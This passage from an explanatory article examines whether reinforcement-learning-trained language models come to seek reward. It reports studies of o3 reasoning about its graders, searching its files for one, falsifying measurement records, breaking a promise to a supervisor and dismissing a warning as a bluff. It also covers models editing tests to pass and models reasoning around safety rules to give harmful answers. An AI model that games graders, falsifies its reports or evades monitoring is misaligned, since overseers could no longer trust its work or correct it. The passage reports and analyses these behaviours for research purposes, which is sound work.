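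This is only a weak test of Byrnes's argument. Before the researchers rewarded any cheating, the models with the constitution cheated about as often as the original on another set of coding problems, so the rule had little effect on their behavior there. Nothing suggests that the models predicted how the rewards would change them.

In a companion experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, models with the constitution argued that the rules didn't apply, rather than rejecting them, for instance because the object was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. A model that protects its goals by reasoning about them can evidently also reason its way around them, and this danger has to be weighed against Byrnes's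 argument.

### Reasoning about graders during training

Developers can often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The study examined a period of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, that aimed only to make o3 more capable. During this training, the share of o3's answers on behavioural tests that contained a remark about its alignment being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

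That often-quoted figure measures how often the model noticed a certain kind of test, not how often it sought reward. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a broader behavior they called "metagaming", in which a model reasons about who or what might be scoring or monitoring it, beyond what the task mentions. Metagaming became more common during training on both safety tests and difficult engineering tasks, and the model also searched its files for a grader more often.

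Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also hadn't simply learned to cheat, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work, for example when a model reasons about what hidden tests might check. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that a habit useful in many tasks could spread even if it rarely led to cheating.

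Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the end of this stretch of training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recording measurements that break a limit, with pressure to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Reporting on a coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

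On the first test, the rate at which the model falsified its records also fell, from 95.2 per cent of attempts to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether it had learned better motives or learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, occurring in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that the transcripts show metagaming at all. The transcripts are hard to interpret because the model cycles through many guesses about what its scorers want, sometimes using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" whose meaning shifted during training.

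### A number that earns reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* avoids some of this confusion with a simpler experiment. As in the earlier test with odd and even numbers, a hint about reward contradicts the instruction. The late version of o3 followed the hint more consistently than an early version or the released model did.

The model's response depended on what the hint seemed to mean. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints labelled as a score or grade, but not hints whose labels suggested something bad, such as a cost or loss. It also followed a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone. This looks more like the use of a general concept of reward, which a model could have acquired in pretraining, than a fixed habit of copying whatever stands beside the instruction.

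Warnings reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. The model sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers wrote that following it would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. When they wrote that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed, the model sometimes decided that this was probably a bluff.

The discussion under the post focused on why a model would do this. One participant thought that only a model that wanted reward in the current episode would cheat so openly, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid exposing it. The post's author replied that getting caught in a toy test was unlikely to make a company retrain its model, so a model with a long-term plan might judge the risk worth taking. The author concluded that nobody could yet tell which kind of model this was.

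### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The model may also treat a hint in the prompt as part of the instructions, or recognise the exercise as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's training instead. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a world in which OpenAI's graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

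Suppose the first copy was given documents in which graders prefer double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. If it writes double quotes 90 per cent of the time and the second copy does so 20 per cent of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed only users' preferences would show the opposite gap. The documents never describe a model obeying its grader, so the copies can't be imitating one.

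The method was applied to four stages of o3's training. Over those stages, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew when averaged across 14 kinds of coding task, though the increase was clear on only some of them. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In one later task, where the choice is more serious, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by breaking the promise.

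| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted. The copies came from the same model and differed only in the documents they had been given, so comparing them gives better evidence about motives than a chain of thought that mentions reward. However, the documents may have changed the copies in other ways, and the evidence that this dependence grew during training comes from a single run.

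The method also found a difference in Redwood's test-editing models. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention test files, so learning to edit tests seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.

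Models also track graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently inside its network, and that suppressing its representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. If so, thoughts about the grader were helping the model earn reward. Turner expects reinforcement to strengthen such thoughts when they help in this way.

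### Whether this is reward optimization

Turner replied in December 2025 that nearly all of the cheating seen in language models was specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of a real solution has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it hasn't tried to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks the term "reward hacking" misled people, including him. He had drafted a post conceding that part of his 2022 essay was wrong before he remembered that the essay wasn't about specification gaming.

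He also cautioned against taking a chain of thought literally. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do well, or may be repeating how AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward in itself. Only the last possibility would contradict his view.

Turner set out what would prove his claim wrong. Someone would have to publish a model trained with standard reinforcement learning that, in varied settings, chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal. A second, stricter prediction requires evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement rather than from stories about misbehaving AIs, such as the same result in a model that was not trained on text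 about AI.

None of the experiments so far meets these conditions. When o3 broke its promise, it still finished the task, and Redwood's models never had to choose between solving a task and getting a reward. But the conditions are narrower than the definition in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which depends only on what an agent chooses and doesn't require tampering. A model that reliably wrote the rewarded number instead of the requested one could arguably fit that definition, at least in the toy environment, without counting against Turner's prediction.

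Turner's description of the evidence as "basically pure" specification gaming is also too strong. Rewriting a test that decides the reward interferes with the reward process. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts test rewriting and reward tampering in the same category because both alter the medium through which people oversee a model. Turner can still say that such a model may not care about reward, but that is a claim about its motives, and the label "specification gaming" doesn't establish it.

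Other critics think Turner's claim covers too few agents to matter. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some critics go further and call the model-free agents in Turner's essay an outdated class that doesn't include language models. They are mistaken about training methods, since language models can be trained with model-free algorithms. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, and Khursheed and colleagues used GRPO, a close relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task.

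The criticism is stronger when applied to the agents those methods produce. A participant in the same discussion argued that language models already contain models of the world before any reinforcement, so a model-free algorithm may be training an agent that can plan. The tidying robot would then have known enough from the start to foresee the effect of the cloth. Ignorance would no longer protect such an agent from wireheading, but it doesn't follow that the agent would rank its plans by reward.

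Some researchers hold a third view, between these two. They think that models such as o3 want to complete the task as graded, and will tamper with tests if that counts as finishing, sometimes in ways that training never rewarded, but wouldn't change the stored reward. They also think a model would come to want the stored reward only if it found an opportunity to change it during training, which they expect to be very difficult in a well-built system. This is close to Turner's original argument, except that the obstacle is difficulty rather than the danger of death. Others find it quite plausible that a model would discover such an opportunity, and point out that people become addicted to drugs.

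There is less evidence about agents' motives outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. This is consistent with either a desire for reward or a desire to pass the task as graded.

### Cheating on a task and exploiting a reward

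Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of evidence as one. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task someone gave it in words. If training rewards flattery, a model that learns to flatter people is exploiting a misspecified reward, but it is not cheating on any stated task. A model can also learn to cheat on tasks without exploiting a misspecified reward. It can learn this from documents about cheating, or from training that rewards only correct answers, perhaps because it has learned to persist at all costs.

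We can identify task gaming by watching the model work, but to identify an exploited reward we also have to know how developers trained the model. A user who catches a model rewriting a test therefore can't tell whether reward ever encouraged this, let alone whether the model wants reward. The remedies also differ, since developers can repair a flawed reward, but a model that would rather cheat than admit failure may need training that teaches it that failure is acceptable.

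For a model that really seeks reward, the distinction nearly disappears, because earning a high reward is itself the task it is trying to game. The post's author knew of no such model. The July 2026 results for o3 seriously challenge that statement if a reward seeker is any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, but much less so if it must value reward for its own sake.

### Observations that would separate the views

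The three accounts of what models want make the same predictions as long as passing the tests, pleasing the grader and receiving reward occur together. To distinguish the accounts, researchers would have to study models in situations where these outcomes don't all occur together, such as the following.

| What the model wants | It can edit the tests, which decide its reward | It believes the tests no longer affect its reward | It can raise the stored reward and leave the task undone |
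|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intended | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |
| To pass the task as graded | Edits the tests if that is easier | Still tries to pass the tests | Leaves the stored reward alone |
| To receive reward | Edits the tests if that is easier | Loses interest in the tests | Raises the stored reward |

Most published examples of cheating belong to the first situation, where a model that wants to pass and a model that wants reward do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues come closest to the second, since they changed what a model believed about its grader and its behaviour changed to match. Turner's prediction is about the choice in the third situation. A fair test of it would have to make clear to the model that solving the task would bring no reward, because otherwise the model might solve the task to get the reward.

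A model with a long-term plan could still imitate any of the three. Models can also recognise such a choice as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model sided with users over its grader because it had concluded that the graders would reward this. An experimenter who recorded only the final choice would have counted the model as loyal to the user.
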